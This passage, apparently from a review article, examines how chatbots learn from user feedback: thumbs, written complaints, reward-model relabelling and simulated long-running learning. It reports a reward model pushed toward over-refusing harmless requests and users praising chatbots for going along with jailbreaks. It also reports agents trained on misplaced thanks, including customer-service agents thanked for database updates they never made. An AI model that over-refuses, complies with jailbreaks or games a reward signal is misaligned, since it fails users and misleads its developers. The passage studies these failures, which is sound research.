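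About 94 percent of the messages that expressed an opinion were negative, but most of the thumbs from Claude's users were up. The figures come from different chatbots and different years, but the gap seems too large to be explained by differences in answer quality alone. People probably write when they want something fixed, whereas pressing a thumb fixes nothing and is an easy way to say thanks. If a company switched from counting thumbs to counting written reactions, its satisfaction rate could fall sharply even if its answers stayed the same.

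Peng and colleagues wanted to train a reward model on these reactions, so they needed more positive examples. They counted engaged follow-up questions as mildly positive and relabelled 12,310 neutral messages as positive because they were close to a positive message on the same topic. In a check of 20 cases, 90 percent supported the relabelling, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be as low as 70 percent.

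Even a clear complaint can be a poor guide to whether an answer was good. People often object when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even when refusing is right. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such complaints, and it corrected about 572 labels in a final collection of 186,000. They then tested the smaller of their two reward models with and without this correction.

| What the reward model should prefer | Success without the correction | Success with the correction |
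|---|---|---|
| A refusal of a sensitive request | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| A helpful answer to a harmless request | 97.0% | 72.0% |

Correcting 0.3 percent of the labels shifted the reward model a long way from helpfulness towards caution. It became far better at recognising justified refusals, but worse at recognising when no refusal was necessary.

Liu and colleagues noticed the opposite problem, that some users praised chatbots for going along with jailbreaks. Both the complaints about refusals and the praise for jailbreaks were clear and sincere, but the users wanted something the developer didn't want to provide.

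### Does written feedback make a model better?

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from complaints. Liu and colleagues collected conversations in which users had complained about an answer, then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers, once with the complaint included and once with only the original request. They trained two small models on each set of new answers and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones.

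| Model and test | Trained on answers written without the complaint | Trained on answers written with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

These figures come from WildChat complaints. Using complaints from another collection also lowered both WildBench scores, but it raised only one of the two MT-Bench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench, the harder test, may need different skills, or that its requests are already detailed. Learning from complaints might teach a model to guess at unstated wishes when it should follow the instructions closely.

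Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual way of testing it is flawed. They had two models revise answers that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Another model checked whether each revision fixed the problem. Seeing the complaint raised the share of revisions that did from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one.

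Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a model judge which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the complaint. When only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision just 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. They found that the judge tended to favour changes of style over corrections of substance.

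Liu and colleagues' own results give this argument some support. In one comparison, a reward model given only the original request scored the answer written with the complaint higher just 19 percent of the time. When the model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48 percent. Hiding what the user wanted clearly biased the test against feedback, but with that bias removed, answers written with the complaint only roughly tied with those written without it.

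The repair rates have the opposite bias, because they measure whether an answer addressed a complaint that only one of the two versions had taken into account. Human reviewers also agreed only weakly with the automatic check on real complaints (0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The evidence is better for errors the researchers planted, where agreement was 0.81. These tests also varied how much the model learned about the error.

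| What the model learned | Errors repaired by the larger model | Errors repaired by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs down generally shows a developer only that something was wrong, while a good reason menu can also show what was wrong. For the smaller model, a full correction helped about three times as much as a bare complaint. But a language model that knew the exact error wrote all this feedback, and real users are often less precise.

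Before using the real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to select the ones that should apply to all future users who made the same request. The model kept only 47.9 percent, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 percent of a sample of its decisions. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. That complaint is clear, but not everyone who asks for a pasta recipe wants a vegan one.

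By this estimate, more than half of written complaints shouldn't change a pooled model, even if the developer fully understands them. They may be exactly the right data for a personal model. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without separating these from the rest, which may partly explain their poor results on detailed requests.

Both sides could be right, because they tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint helps a model fix the answer the user complained about. Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints help a model answer other people's questions, and found little sign of that on the harder test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training too, but haven't tested this.

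### Is it safer to ignore unclear reactions?

Peng and colleagues left the remaining neutral messages out of their training data because they contained no clear signal. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from filtered reactions for weeks. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A separate model used the reactions to pick out the attempts that seemed successful, and the shopping model trained on those every night.

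An early version of the reader sometimes scored polite messages as approval. One user who had wanted loafers left without any, but wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me", and the reader gave that message the top score. In three of five runs, the model learned from one to three such reactions on the first night and then practically stopped buying anything.

Kongsilp then built a stricter reader that first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It discarded silence, sarcasm, hedging and thanks for trying. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0 percent of polite complaints and surrenders as success, compared with 15.8 percent for the earlier version. It also missed more real approval. It identified 59 percent of plain acceptances, down from 70 percent.

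After two weeks, four of the five runs with the stricter reader scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 of a model that learned from the true outcomes. The fifth had fallen to 0 after learning from one misread surrender. By day 60, the other four runs had dropped to between 9 and 22, while the model that learned from the true outcomes still scored 62.

The strict reader supplied only about two lessons a day, a tenth as many as the true outcomes did. This shortage may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp isn't sure, because some earlier runs had gone two weeks without declining on even fewer lessons.

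Filtering also gives less weight to people who don't praise good answers. If Ben likes an answer but just moves on to his next request, a strict reader discards his reaction. A more lenient reader would include it, along with reactions from people who moved on because they had given up.

Even a correct reading of a reaction doesn't help when the user can't tell whether the task succeeded. In a second test, the model handled customer service for airlines and shops, and the simulated customers couldn't see the database it was supposed to update. They sincerely thanked it for work it hadn't done. Of the conversations the strict reader accepted, 80 percent were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that the larger of two models completed fell from 23 percent to 4 percent. Learning from true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13 percent, so misplaced thanks can't explain the whole decline.

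All the users were simulated, and the models were far smaller than commercial chatbots. In the shop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase rather than to choose better products. Kongsilp also designed the stricter reader after seeing the earlier one fail with the same kind of user. The scores therefore give little idea of how a commercial chatbot would perform, but a bigger model wouldn't let customers see the database. Someone who wrongly believes that an airline has cancelled their booking will report a success whether the company uses a menu, a survey or a text box.
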